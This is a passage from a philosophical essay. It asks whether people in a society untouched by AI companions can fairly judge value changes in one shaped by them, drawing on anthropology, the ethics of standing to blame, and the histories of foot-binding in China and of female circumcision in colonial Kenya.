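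Understanding may itself become harder, because moral concepts can lose their force. In Fricker's example, the Elizabethans could have moral knowledge that their queen was chaste, and that knowledge included admiration. Most people now can establish only that she met the conditions for something others once believed was a virtue. "A faithful friend" could lose its force in A in the same way. People there would know what the phrase used to mean but would no longer feel ashamed of failing to be one. B would be valuable because the phrase would still have its force there.

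None of this entitles people who cherish friendship today to force it on their descendants. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), argues that later generations are the only group whose values we can influence but will never confront in practice. He thinks we should leave them free inquiry and the habit of reflection, but "not try to seal determinate values into future society." He adds that if new developments gave us more influence over their outlook, we would do better not to use it. Systems that millions of children talk to every day are such a development. His advice applies equally to a ministry in A that would program companions to preach the old values and to a company whose companions already teach new ones.

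Williams also describes a case in which people come to accept a way of life for bad reasons. Martians threaten to destroy the Earth unless people agree on a certain form of ethical life, and within a couple of generations people do agree. To sustain the agreement, the Martians would have to maintain the terror, destroy people's power of reflection or supply a powerful myth. But if people could live that way stably and reflectively without any of these, Williams says, the Martians must have given them a satisfactory way of life after all.

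By this test, A's new life could be good even though nobody chose it through reflection. But A's members would have to still approve of it when free to think it over, knowing the alternatives and without a companion there to reassure them.

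## Anthropological objections to speaking of outside cultures

So far, this report has treated B as a single judge with a single set of values. Many anthropologists and philosophers would object to this even if they thought relativism was false. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, for example, criticises the usual picture of cultures in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). According to Feleppa's *Review of Familiar Places* (2000), she aims to defend moral objectivity in the book.

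### Who speaks for B

Moody-Adams's complaint is partly about evidence. An anthropologist who writes that a people believes something has usually talked to a few of its members, who may have presented their own view as everyone's. She doubts that a culture is a unified whole with one moral outlook that any well-placed member could state.

In *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish translation of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argues that the concept of culture makes groups look more coherent, timeless and separate than they are. Anthropologists had welcomed "culture" as an improvement on "race", because people learn their culture and can change it, but many came to treat cultural differences as almost equally fixed. Her counterexamples include people she calls "halfies", whose identity is mixed because of migration, education abroad or parentage.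 She recommends writing about particular people and what happened to them. Readers who follow one Bedouin family through a quarrel over a marriage will find it harder to believe that "the Bedouin" simply obey rules.

The philosopher Uma Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, adds that fixed pictures of a culture often suit its more powerful members. Her examples include sati, the burning of Hindu widows. Most Hindu communities did not practise it, but nineteenth-century arguments between British officials and Indian men turned it into a symbol of Indian tradition. Narayan also warns that feminists who have stopped generalising about all women can end up generalising about "Western" and "Third World" women instead. She thinks some relativists make the same mistake about cultures.

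The same could happen in B. Suppose friends there visit one another constantly, and women cook for the guests and sit up with the dying. The older men, whom a visiting researcher would probably meet first, might call A's empty living rooms a terrible loss. Their daughters-in-law might think a machine that would listen to an old man's stories all night sounded wonderful. Neither opinion is "B's judgement", and a plea to respect cultures, like the 1947 statement's, does not settle which opinion deserves respect.

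However, the proposal to consult outsiders does not require cultures to have clear borders. Exposure varies from person to person, so a nurse in A who has never used an AI companion may be less exposed than a student in B who has three. Abu-Lughod's halfies might be good judges on the contact model, since many know two ways of life without fully taking up either. If cultures were sealed, nobody in B could understand A well enough to judge it.

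A drawback of treating individuals as the judges is that a critic of A who wants a particular verdict needs to find only one person in B who will give it.

### Which past to compare with

Every society is always changing, so anyone who calls a change a loss is comparing the present with a moment they chose from the past. The objection is that this treats the society of that moment as the authentic version.

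Anthropologists have often described societies as more isolated from the modern world than they were. From the late nineteenth century, many in North America practised what later scholars called salvage ethnography, the hurried recording of languages and customs they expected to disappear. They asked the oldest people they could find about life before the reservations, and often described that life as if it were still going on. The photographer Edward Curtis took a similar approach. One of his best-known pictures shows two Piegan men in their lodge. The original photograph includes a clock between them, which Curtis or his staff removed before publication.

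The moment someone chooses to represent a culture may also be more recent than it seems. In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a collection edited by Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, Hugh Trevor-Roper credits the modern kilt to an eighteenth-century English ironmaster. Ranger's chapter describes how officials in colonial Africa wanted a fixed body of "customary law" and asked chiefs and older men what the customs were. He writes that older people appealed to tradition to keep control over the young, and men to keep control over women. He later preferred to call such traditions "imagined", because Africans had kept reshaping them for their own purposes.

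Narayan describes a related habit, "selective labelling", in which people with power present the changes they like as compatible with their culture and the changes they dislike as a betrayal of it. If an elder in B owns a motorbike and a television but thinks that only his granddaughter's phone is destroying tradition, he is probably objecting to something about his granddaughter rather than to the loss of tradition.

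Judging people by how closely they match an authentic past can do them serious harm. In 1978, Brazil's military government planned to "emancipate" Indigenous people whom it considered "acculturated". In *The Falling Sky* (Kopenawa and Albert, 2013), the anthropologist Bruce Albert describes the plan as a cover for seizing their land. His co-author, Davi Kopenawa, is a shaman and political leader of the Yanomami, who live in the rainforest on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela.

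Albert had made a similar mistake. When he first saw Kopenawa, that same year, Kopenawa was wearing tight jeans and working as an interpreter for the government's Indian agency. Albert took him for an assimilated employee of the state. Albert then began photographing a group of shamans with a flash, and Kopenawa told him to stop, saying that Albert was tangling the paths of their spirits.

The Yanomami have no untouched past to serve as a standard. Their numbers grew from the nineteenth century onwards, and specialists generally credit bananas and metal tools, which the Yanomami got by trading with or raiding neighbours who dealt with colonists. In the late 1980s, some 40,000 gold prospectors entered their territory in Brazil and polluted its rivers with mercury. In three years, malaria and respiratory infections killed nearly 13% of the Yanomami there. People can call these deaths and this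 damage a loss without believing in a pure Yanomami past.

To claim a loss, someone only has to say what is gone, who had it and when. If a town closes a hospital that opened forty years ago, it has lost a hospital, even though people lived there for centuries without one. Someone from another society can say that adults in a society saw a friend every week twenty years ago and now see one every month, without claiming that the society was ever ideal.

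The choice of starting date still affects how the claim sounds. If people in A had met friends monthly for most of the past century, and weekly only during a short period of high wages and short working hours, the recent fall would be real but less unusual. Critics should therefore give figures for several dates.

Refusing to use any old baseline would also be a mistake. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they noticed later declines but not earlier ones. The reference-group effect could similarly hide a decline in friendship from people in A.

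### Critics invented for a home audience

A third objection is that the outsider who condemns a powerful society is often an invention of that society. In 1920, the German writer Erich Scheurmann published *Der Papalagi* as the speeches of a Samoan chief, Tuiavii of Tiavea, who had supposedly visited Europe. "Papalagi" is Samoan for white people. Tuiavii warns the islanders about Europeans' love of money, their worry about time, and the cinemas and newspapers that fill their heads.

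Scheurmann says in his introduction, reproduced in Fandom's *The Papalagi*, that the chief, Tuiavii, had not yet delivered the speeches and never wanted them printed. He says he was publishing them without Tuiavii's consent because white people could learn from a man "still closely bound to nature". This story also explained in advance why no Samoan had heard the speeches and why the chief would not vouch for them.

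WilderUtopia's *Der Papalagi, Erich Scheurmann* reports that the German ethnologist Horst Cain made an influential attack on the book in 1975. The article *the papalagi* (2020) explains that Cain, a specialist in Samoan, found many discrepancies in the language of the speeches and concluded that Scheurmann had written them himself as a veiled commentary on German society. Scheurmann had met a high chief and several lesser ones in Samoa, and seems to have based Tuiavii on more than one of them. When the anthropologist Grant McCall lectured on the book to Samoans in the late 1990s, they told him it puzzled them.

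Senft (1999), in *Weird Papalagi and a fake Samoan Chief*, writes that most scholars of the Pacific had long known Erich Scheurmann's *Der Papalagi* was a fabrication, while publishers kept reprinting it as fact. He also accuses Scheurmann of plagiarising Hans Paasche, a German pacifist who had already invented an African traveller to criticise Germany.

Scheurmann could have written the same book whatever Samoans thought of Europe, so it is no evidence of what they thought. Some of his complaints may still be right. Readers can consider for themselves whether newspapers leave people distracted, and the argument is as good from a German as from a Samoan. But readers have no reason to give it extra weight as an outsider's view.

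Chief Seattle, by contrast, was a real leader of the Suquamish and Duwamish peoples of Puget Sound, and he made a speech to the territory's governor in 1854. He spoke Lushootseed, and an interpreter probably put his words into Chinook Jargon, a trade language with a small vocabulary, before anyone put them into English. No transcript survives. Thirty-three years after the speech, a settler named Henry Smith published an English version based on notes he said he had taken at the time. It appeared in the *Seattle Sunday Star* of 29 October 1887, according to the Burke Museum's *chief seattle bibliography*.

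According to a text from Seattle's Museum of History and Industry, posted on Synaptic, this is the only eyewitness account, and its ornate style is probably partly that of Smith, who had a reputation as a poet. In the 1960s, William Arrowsmith turned Smith's Victorian English into plainer prose.

The famous version came later, in the winter of 1971–72, when the screenwriter Ted Perry used the speech as a model for the script of *Home*, a film about ecology for the Southern Baptist Convention. In *Chief Seattle's Speech*, Perry (1972) has the chief ask how anyone can buy or sell the sky. The producers left Perry's name off the credits, and the public took his words for Seattle's.

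In Perry's script, Chief Seattle has seen a thousand buffalo rotting on the prairie, shot by white men from a passing train. No buffalo lived near Puget Sound, where Seattle lived, and the first railway across the plains opened three years after he died. The historian David Buerge, quoted by Snopes, calls Seattle "probably our greatest manufactured prophet".

Welch (2024) points out in *Interpretations of Chief siaʔɬs speech and character* that the film also changed Seattle's views on religion. In Smith's version, the chief doubts that his people and the settlers can share a God, whereas in the film they do. Baptists worried about pollution therefore heard a nineteenth-century chief agree with them about both God and the environment. Despite its faults, Smith's version would have given them more to think about, because its chief disagrees with Christians about God.

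### The dispute over Kondiaronk

Scholars still argue about a set of dialogues published in 1703 by the Baron de Lahontan, a French officer who had served in Canada. In them, Lahontan talks with a Huron-Wendat man called Adario, who attacks French religion, law and money and says he would never live as the French do because they are not free.

Many scholars have read Adario as a mouthpiece for Lahontan's own opinions. David Graeber and David Wengrow reject this in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), arguing that Adario's speeches largely preserve the views of Kondiaronk, a Wendat statesman and celebrated debater whom Lahontan knew. As Crooked Timber's *The Dawn of Everything, Part 2* (2021) explains, they point out that commentators have treated the quality of Adario's arguments as a sign that a European wrote them, which assumes that a Wendat statesman could not have argued so well.

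Graeber and Wengrow also point out that Lahontan spoke Indigenous languages and that missionaries reported similar criticisms from other Wendat people. They claim that such arguments became central to Enlightenment thought about freedom and equality. Missé summarises that thesis in *Radical Enlightenment* but calls the dialogue fictional.

The literary scholar Robbie Richardson, in *The Indigenous Critique*, calls the claim to have found Kondiaronk's authentic voice contentious. Commonplace's *as deep as it is vast* suggests that Graeber and Wengrow know European intellectual history less well than archaeology, and expects scholars to keep debating whether they rely too heavily on a literary character. Chicago Review's *david graeber the dawn of everything* reports that the historian David Bell accused them of errors about Jean-Jacques Rousseau that came "perilously close to scholarly malpractice",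 and that Wengrow quickly replied. The alleged errors concern what Europeans did with the ideas, so they don't settle whether Kondiaronk had those ideas first.

Graeber and Wengrow are right that eloquence is no sign of forgery, but showing that Kondiaronk could have made these arguments does not show that he did. Nobody can now tell which lines in Lahontan's book are his. Lahontan wrote in French, years after leaving Canada, and had his own grievances against the French authorities. Kondiaronk died in 1701, so he never had the chance to correct the book.

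Some of the missionaries' reports are better evidence. Gabriel Sagard, a friar who lived among the Wendat in 1623 and 1624, wrote that they severely blamed the French for having so many beggars and not helping them. He had come to convert the Wendat, so he had less reason than Lahontan to invent criticism of France and attribute it to them. Even so, missionaries sometimes held up Indigenous people as an example to shame Christians at home.

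### How Kopenawa and Albert made *The Falling Sky*

Davi Kopenawa himself asked the anthropologist Bruce Albert to turn his words into a book, which became *The Falling Sky*. In December 1989, after seeing a television report on the gold rush, Kopenawa had recorded three tapes in Yanomami for Albert, describing what was happening and asking for help in spreading his message. Albert had studied the Yanomami since 1975 and spoke Kopenawa's language.

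Kopenawa and Albert recorded their interviews from 1989 to 2001, entirely in Yanomami. Sponsel's (2014) review of *The Falling Sky* puts the total at 93 hours. Albert transcribed more than a thousand pages and translated them into French. He explains in the book's final chapter that he cut his own questions, repetitions and digressions, combined different tellings of the same story, and sometimes added a few words for clarity. He also arranged the material into 24 chapters. He describes the "I" in these chapters as double because the spoken words are Kopenawa's and the written form is his own. In March 2008, the two men revised the text together in Kopenawa's village and agreed on the final version.

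So this critic exists, wanted the book, and could object to it. José Antonio Kelly, an anthropologist who studies the Yanomami, writes in Anthropology Book Forum that the translation keeps features of Yanomami speech, such as stressing a point by denying its opposite. But Kelly calls his review a tribute, so it is hardly a hostile test of the translation.

Kopenawa doesn't condemn everything that comes from outside. In the 1989 recording, he asked Albert to help set up an emergency health programme. He wants the doctors and rejects the gold miners, so he is judging each separately, which gives his rejections more weight.

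Because Albert combined several tellings, readers cannot tell what Kopenawa said on any one occasion, what order he said it in, or what Albert left out. Albert also explained the successive drafts to Kopenawa, so Kopenawa's approval may have depended partly on how Albert described them.

Borofsky (2015) points out in *Like a bridge over troubled waters* that nobody knows how far Kopenawa speaks for other Yanomami, either. Brazil alone has about 230 local Yanomami groups. Kopenawa mentions relatives and neighbours who wanted manufactured goods or were drawn to Christianity, but readers hear about them only from him. A Yanomami who had never become a shaman or won international prizes might describe white people quite differently.

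Kopenawa also had a political aim. Borofsky thinks he tried to win support by showing how Yanomami beliefs fit certain Western ideals and Western criticisms of the West. Sponsel reports that Kopenawa began to talk about ecology when he realised that doing so could help defend the forest. This doesn't make him insincere, since he had been defending the forest for good reasons of his own. But when he expresses views that Western environmentalists already hold, it is hard to know how many of them he reached independently.

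His remarks on poverty are less open to this doubt. On a visit to New York, he was shocked that people who made so many goods could leave others in the Bronx hungry and in torn clothes, call them "poor" and look away. According to Sagard, the Wendat had said something very similar about France more than 350 years earlier. The two peoples lived thousands of miles apart and had no known contact, so their agreement is some evidence that they had noticed something real. The evidence is weaker because Europeans wrote down both complaints.

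### Checks on a reported judgement

Anyone in A who reads that people in B are appalled by AI companions should want to know several things about the report:

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Who answered? | How many people, their ages, sexes and incomes, and how the researchers chose them |
| Who asked? | Who paid for the work, and whether they sell companions or campaign against them |
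| In which language? | The original wording, a second translation by someone who has not seen the first, and whether the speakers could correct the final text |
| Could they approve? | Whether the questions allowed praise and mixed answers, and whether anyone risked punishment for giving them |
| Who disagreed? | How many people took each side, and the dissenters' reasons |

The first question rules out a language model imitating a villager from B, because nobody in B has answered.

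The first and last questions matter even when every quotation is genuine. Suppose each person in B rejects 70% of losses and 40% of good changes, the same rates given earlier for B as a whole, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a journalist picks one person at random and that person rejects a change, the chance that the change is a loss rises from 50% to 64%, as before.

Suppose the journalist interviews three people and quotes only one who rejects the change. At least one of the three would object to 97% of losses, but also to 78% of good changes, so the quotation raises the chance that the change is a loss only to 55%. With ten interviews, the journalist could find an objector to more than 99% of good changes, and the quotation would leave the chance at about 50%.

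The full count would be much more informative than one angry quotation. If seven of the ten reject the change, the chance of a loss is 86%, and if four do, it is 13%, but the journalist could have printed the same quotation in both cases. Real counts would be less informative than these figures suggest, because people who share a village, a religion or a television channel tend to make the same mistakes.

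## Who is entitled to criticise another society

Suppose researchers report every answer fairly, and most people in B think that A has changed for the worse. Someone in A may still ask, "Who are you to say so?" Premise 5 is that people in B are entitled to say so. Whether they are depends on what they do with their opinion. They can keep it to themselves, voice it, blame somebody in A, or try to make A change, and each needs more justification than the one before.

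### From judging to interfering

A farmer in B reads that many people in A die with only an app beside them, and decides this is a loss. To judge this responsibly, she needs good evidence and a willingness to hear the other side, but she doesn't need anyone's permission.

Voicing a criticism affects other people. A woman in A whose father died that way last week might find the remark cruel, and a politician might use it for purposes the farmer would hate. The farmer therefore needs some reason to think that speaking will do more good than harm. An invitation to comment usually provides one, and the proposal to consult outsiders is such an invitation.

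Blame also requires someone who is responsible. If A's values drifted without anyone choosing the result, there may be nobody to blame for the change as a whole, though someone may be to blame for parts of it, such as a hospital manager who gave patients an app when they had asked for a relative. Some philosophers think that blame is a kind of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes J. J. C. Smart's view that to blame people is to grade them in a way that implies they are responsible. Even on that view, saying "A has lost something" blames nobody, because it doesn't imply that anyone is responsible for the loss.

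Interference needs the most justification. If B's government secretly funded a party in A that promised to ban companions, people in A would have to live with a decision they had no part in. B would need some authority to act, a good chance of success and no gentler way to get the same result. B would not gain any of these just by being right about the loss. Similarly, a doctor may be right that her neighbour drinks too much, but that does not entitle her to break into his house and pour out his alcohol.

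People who ask "Who are you to judge?" are often objecting to blame or interference. Someone in A who fears a foreign campaign against companions has good reason to resist it, but does not yet have a reason to ignore the farmer's opinion.

### Standing to blame

People can deserve blame even when it would be inappropriate for a particular critic to blame them, as Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out. Philosophers say that such a critic lacks "standing". Fritz and Miller's *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing* takes an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which Tom Buchanan berates Gatsby for having an affair with Tom's wife while unapologetically keeping a mistress himself. Tom lacks the standing to blame Gatsby, even though Gatsby may well deserve blame.

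The philosopher G. A. Cohen prompted much of the recent debate with "Casting the First Stone" (2006), a paper about Israel's condemnation of Palestinian terrorism during the Intifada. People who face an accusation can deny the act or defend it. They can also challenge the accuser instead, by replying "you do it too" or "you helped to cause this". Cohen thought that Palestinians could fairly make both replies to Israel, though neither would excuse terrorism.

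*Casting the first stone*, a later article that borrows Cohen's title, argues that his own condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and came from anger, so he had no standing to voice it. Somebody else could presumably question the standing of that article's author. Arguments about standing can continue indefinitely without anyone returning to whether the original accusation was true.

On most accounts, critics usually lose standing because they are hypocrites, because they are complicit in what they criticise, or because the matter is none of their business. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, thinks that hypocrisy is the basic problem. In his view, hypocrites lack standing because they are not committed to the values they appeal to, and complicity removes standing only when it reveals the same lack of commitment. He treats the requirement that the matter be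 the critic's business as a condition on something other than standing. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *The Beam and the Mote*, also thinks that hypocrites lack standing because they lack commitment. He adds that hypocritical blame is wrong, other things being equal, because it treats the person blamed as an inferior.

The most likely charge against B is hypocrisy, since companions may already be on sale there. Suppose B's education minister denounces A's companions while buying the same software for B's schools. The minister is a hypocrite, but the farmer isn't one just because she lives in the same country. A student in B who talks to a companion every night, wishes he didn't and warns his friends against it isn't a hypocrite either, because he holds the values he fails to live by. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* explains that the usual condition against hypocrisy also makes an exception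 for critics who have made adequate efforts to correct their own fault.

People in B may also help to build what they criticise. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for less than two dollars an hour. If people in B do similar work for companies in A that make AI companions, someone in A could call them complicit. But a labeller with no other job offer has almost no say over the product, and is much less complicit than the owner of the firm that employs her. She may also know more than the users do about how the companion was trained to sound caring.

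Finally, if the change stayed in A, people there could fairly answer blame by saying that their friendships are none of B's business. But A's companies may export their AI companions, and developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so children in B could grow up with products shaped by A's tastes. Their parents would then have a claim to speak about those tastes.

But having a stake can also bias people. Adam Smith's neutral nations were fair judges of a war because they had no stake in it, yet by the usual rules of standing, this would leave them with no business blaming anyone. Similarly, a worried parent in B may have a better claim to criticise A than a scholar there who has studied A out of curiosity, but the scholar may still be the better judge.

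### Why a hypocrite can still be right

A lifelong smoker who tells a teenager not to start may have no right to sound stern, but the advice is still correct, and the smoker knows more about smoking than most people.

*Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* raises a difficulty by arguing that when critics breach a condition on standing, we have reason to suspect that their blame is inaccurate or out of proportion. This is often true. The minister in B, for example, may be denouncing A to distract voters from the software contract, and would do so whatever had happened in A.

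But the minister's motive weakens the judgement, and it would do so just as much in someone with a clean record. People in A should discount a critic who would have rejected the change even if it were good, as the earlier probability example does for a dislike of novelty. They shouldn't then discount the judgement again for hypocrisy. Sometimes hypocrisy, or what looks like it, should even give a judgement more weight. When the student who uses a companion every night calls it a loss, nobody can attribute his opinion to unfamiliarity.

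The argument for consulting outsiders therefore doesn't need premise 5. If B's judgement is good evidence, people in A should give it weight even if nobody in B had any right to voice it, much as the police can use a tip from a burglar's rival. Entitlement matters because people in B have to decide how to behave.

### The colonial objection

Much of the distrust of outside critics comes from the history of empire, when moral criticism often accompanied military occupation and taxation. In *Women and Gender in Islam* (1992), the historian Leila Ahmed describes Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907. He condemned the veiling and seclusion of Egyptian women and treated both practices as signs that Egypt needed British guidance. After returning to England, he helped lead the national campaign against votes for women.

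Rulers who want to keep a country have a reason to find its customs disgusting, so their disgust is weak evidence against the customs. Their power also lets them move easily from judging to interfering, which people remember long after the rulers have gone. At international conferences during the UN's Decade for Women (1975–85), some African women protested against Western calls to end female circumcision. Thomas (1996) reports in *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)* that they called these a neo-colonial intrusion that drew attention away from more pressing development problems. But African doctors such as Nawal El Saadawi and Asma El Dareer were also exposing the practice as dangerous, so the dispute did not simply divide Africans from foreigners.

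Like the political argument in the anthropologists' statement of 1947, this objection has much less force if B is the weaker country, because silencing B in the name of anti-colonialism would protect the stronger country from criticism by the weaker one.

The objection returns when somebody powerful takes up B's criticism. During the Cold War, the Soviet government publicised lynchings and racial segregation in the United States. Soviet leaders had deported whole peoples and sent millions to labour camps, so they had no standing to complain about oppression. They would also have condemned America whatever it did, so their condemnation was worthless as evidence. But the lynchings were real, and Americans could check the facts. In 1952, while the Supreme Court was considering school segregation, the US Justice Department told it that racial discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda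 mills". The court ruled against segregated schools in 1954.

If a rival of A broadcast interviews with farmers in B, people in A could likewise check the facts and assume the rival had picked the angriest farmers. They would also have reason to ask what the rival wanted, which might be to damage A's companies or turn A's citizens against one another.

Powerful people within either society could also use the criticism. A government in A might quote B's elders on family duty to push women back into unpaid nursing. Rulers in B might point to lonely deaths in A to justify keeping phones away from their citizens.

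### Connected and distant critics

Even an honest critic with no power may be too far from a society to criticise it usefully. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) argues that good critics belong to the society they criticise and stand only a little to one side of it. One of his examples is John Locke, who argued for religious toleration as a practical consequence of the Protestant theology his readers already accepted. By contrast, Walzer thinks Lenin stood too far away, because he judged Russia by a standard others had developed for distant countries.

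Connected critics know what their neighbours value and can show them where they fall short of it, without first asking them to accept a foreign standard. Critics who share nothing with their audience have little to appeal to, and Walzer worries that they will manipulate or coerce people instead. In A, a connected critic might be a nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients and can remind families that they say nobody should die alone.

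Walzer uses two biblical prophets to contrast criticism from outside a society with criticism from within. Jonah walks into the foreign city of Nineveh and announces that it will fall. Amos attacks the Israelites for oppressing the poor, using laws and memories they already share. Walzer prefers Amos. Yet in the Bible the people of Nineveh repent at once, while a priest tells Amos to go home to Judah. Amos was a bit of an outsider himself, since he came from that neighbouring kingdom.

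A better defence of distant critics is that a critic whose values are close to A's is likely to change along with A. In another twenty years, even the nurse may no longer want company at a deathbed. The farmer in B would still notice that this wish had gone, though she might not persuade anyone in A to care. The two would therefore do better together, since the farmer could point out what people in A no longer see and the nurse could put it in terms they might accept.

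### The end of foot-binding in China

Foreign and Chinese critics worked together against foot-binding. For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet, bending the toes under and forcing the sole towards the heel. The binding was extremely painful and left many women barely able to walk. China's Manchu rulers issued edicts against it in 1665 and 1847, but both failed. Chinese scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect.

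Footbinding then ended within about a generation. Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) gives rates for Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, of 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to years of birth, because women whose feet were already deformed did not recover. Big Think's *How to Change Society* quotes an account of the same data in which 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did.

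Mackie explains how quickly foot-binding ended by treating it as a convention that no family could abandon alone. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would never make a proper marriage, so even those who hated the practice followed it. He compares them to a theatre audience where everyone stands because the people in front are standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

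Groups of families agreed to stop foot-binding together so that their daughters would still find husbands. Members of anti-foot-binding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

A small group could then change a whole district. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 families out of 100 are enough to make the pledge against foot-binding worthwhile for those who take it. If the other families would follow only after 30 had changed, the 20 would remain a minority. Now suppose a campaign persuades everyone that foot-binding is worse than they had thought, so that the others would follow after only 15 had changed. Because 20 already have, the remaining 80 follow.

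Foreigners provided part of the method used against footbinding in China. In 1874, missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society for their converts, with a pledge modelled on the American promise to give up alcohol. Western women started a national society in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese society founded there in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Campaigners told people that nobody else in the world bound women's feet and that foreigners ridiculed China for it. Mackie thinks that foreign condemnation and the example of other countries helped Chinese reformers more than the prejudices of some Western campaigners hindered them.

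People in A might be stuck in a similar way. If everyone's friends are at home with their companions, a person who goes out looking for company will find an empty café. B would then be useful just by showing that people can still live differently. Some American parents already use a pledge like this in the Wait Until 8th campaign, promising not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the child's school year have signed.

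The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah puts more weight on shame in *The Honor Code* (2010). According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he argues that missionaries, businessmen's wives and other foreign women convinced the Chinese that foot-binding dishonoured their nation. He concludes that ending honour killings today will take more than moral exhortation.

A review in The New York Review of Books criticises Appiah for saying nothing about where new ideas of honour come from. It suggests that old moral arguments against duelling gained force because social classes and public opinion were changing. Something similar may have happened in China, which lost a war to Japan in 1895 and was looking for ways to become stronger.

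The campaigners against foot-binding were right, because binding crippled children. But if shame ended the custom, their success is not evidence that they were right, since shame can also end customs that do little harm. Japan's government, for example, banned tattooing in 1872, partly because it feared that Westerners would think the practice barbaric.

### An economic explanation

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that campaigns ended foot-binding in the villages. They interviewed just under 1,800 elderly women across rural China, according to CNN (2017). They report in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that girls who did handwork for income were significantly more likely to have had bound feet. Binding kept a young girl sitting still at dull work such as spinning. Once factories produced cheap cloth, her work earned little and her mother had less reason to bind her feet. Jiao,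 reviewing the book, calls the research ground-breaking and expects it to permanently change historians' view of the practice.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, combined these interviews with an earlier survey of nearly 5,000 women in Sichuan and found the same link with handwork. They found no link between foot-binding and whether a woman had known, as a girl, that the government prohibited it. They also cite earlier research showing that, in the early twentieth century, bound feet did not significantly affect most women's chances of marrying or of marrying into a richer family.

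The result on marriage weakens Mackie's account less than it seems to, since parents would have followed the convention as long as they believed it mattered. The result on prohibitions is also limited, because an old woman's memory of what she knew at six is weak evidence of what her mother knew, and hearing of a ban is different from hearing that foreigners laughed at China. Even the link with handwork could exist because parents gave spinning to girls whose bound feet kept them from doing much else.

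Before Mackie's article appeared, Gates told him that her respondents almost never remembered hearing any campaign against foot-binding. He replied that the campaigns could have reached villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. The surveys provide little evidence about the elite, because they covered mainly rural, inland areas, and both the woman and her father had some education in fewer than 4% of cases.

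Bossen and Gates open their book with the story of a woman whose memories fit both explanations of why footbinding ended. She was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, hit her for crying and told her that nobody would want her with big feet. Her mother then made her walk home and sit down to spin thread. Most likely, campaigns mattered more in the cities and cheap cloth mattered more in the villages, so foreign critics would have had a real but limited part in the change.

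### Female circumcision in colonial Kenya

In Kenya, the outsiders had far more power and got a much worse result. Among the Kikuyu, the Meru and some of their neighbours, girls became women through an initiation that included clitoridectomy, the removal of the clitoris and some or all of the inner labia. In the 1920s, Protestant missionaries pressed the colonial government to restrict it, and from 1929 some missions made their members renounce it. When the Methodist church in Meru demanded a declaration of loyalty in early 1930, its membership fell from seventy to six within weeks.

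The Kikuyu Central Association, an African political organisation, defended the practice. Young people spread a dance-song that accused missionaries, officials and African elders of corrupting custom, seducing young women and stealing land. After that, a missionary could hardly say that the operation injured girls without seeming to take a side in the dispute over land.

Luongo points out in *The Clitoridectomy Controversy in Kenya* that all the main parties called female circumcision a "woman's affair". Yet men made the decisions in that controversy, and they did so again in 1956, when Britain was fighting the Mau Mau rebellion. J. A. Cumber, the district commissioner in Meru, suggested that the district council show its appreciation of the government by accepting a coffee tax and a ban on the practice. A council of male elders approved the ban unanimously. One former headman told Thomas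 that nobody could argue with the authorities at the time. Martha Kanini, the only woman on the district council, remembered Cumber telling her to keep quiet because he wanted men to discuss it.

Girls responded to the ban by buying razor blades and going into the bush to cut one another. In one place, they did so while their parents were still listening to the headman announce it. People called them *Ngaitana*, "I will circumcise myself". Over three years, the authorities charged more than 2,400 people in the African courts, about a third of them girls, and thousands more paid fines to headmen and local councils. The girls often made only shallow cuts, so older women cut many of them again. As the defiance spread, the age of the girls fell from thirteen or fourteen to eight or younger.

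The same former headman thought that without the ban, fewer girls would have done it, because Christianity was spreading quickly. His opinion is hard to test, and Thomas recorded these memories about forty years later. But the ban clearly failed to stop the practice, and court cases had ended by March 1959.

Girls defied the ban because they wanted to become women, and some gave in to taunts and beatings from girls who had already defied it. Nearly all the people Thomas interviewed denied any direct connection with Mau Mau, which weakens the case for describing the girls as rebels against British rule. The British politician Barbara Castle, who raised the matter in Parliament, said she abhorred the practice but thought the ban was the wrong way to end it.

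Many of the women who had defied the ban later chose not to have their own daughters cut, because they came to see cutting as unnecessary or harmful. Thomas mostly interviewed women in areas that were easy to reach, where the practice was reputedly less common, so they may not be typical. But in national health surveys, the share of Kenyan women aged 15 to 49 who had undergone it fell from 38% in 1998 to 15% in 2022, and Kenya's parliament outlawed the practice in 2011.

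The missionaries and officials in Meru were right about the injury, but the ban still failed. This is good evidence that people can be right about a loss and still be wrong to interfere. China and Kenya are much weaker evidence of how often outside criticism works, because historians study famous campaigns and few people record the foreign complaints that were ignored. The two cases also differ in more than their methods, since factory cloth was spreading in China and Meru was in the middle of a rebellion.

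Neither case closely resembles A and B. Both customs injured children's bodies, so critics could point to a harm that parents already cared about, while people in A may not miss the friends they no longer see. The critics in China and Kenya also came from richer and more powerful countries than the people they criticised. B is weaker than A, so its critics would be less likely to provoke defiance in A but much easier to ignore.

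## Global convergence and the loss of independent judges

Campaigners against foot-binding could point out that no other country did it. The proposal to consult outsiders likewise depends on places unlike A continuing to exist. Premise 2 is that AI curation did not form the values of some populations, such as B. That could be true now and false in twenty years, if children in B grow up with the same AI companions and feeds as children in A.

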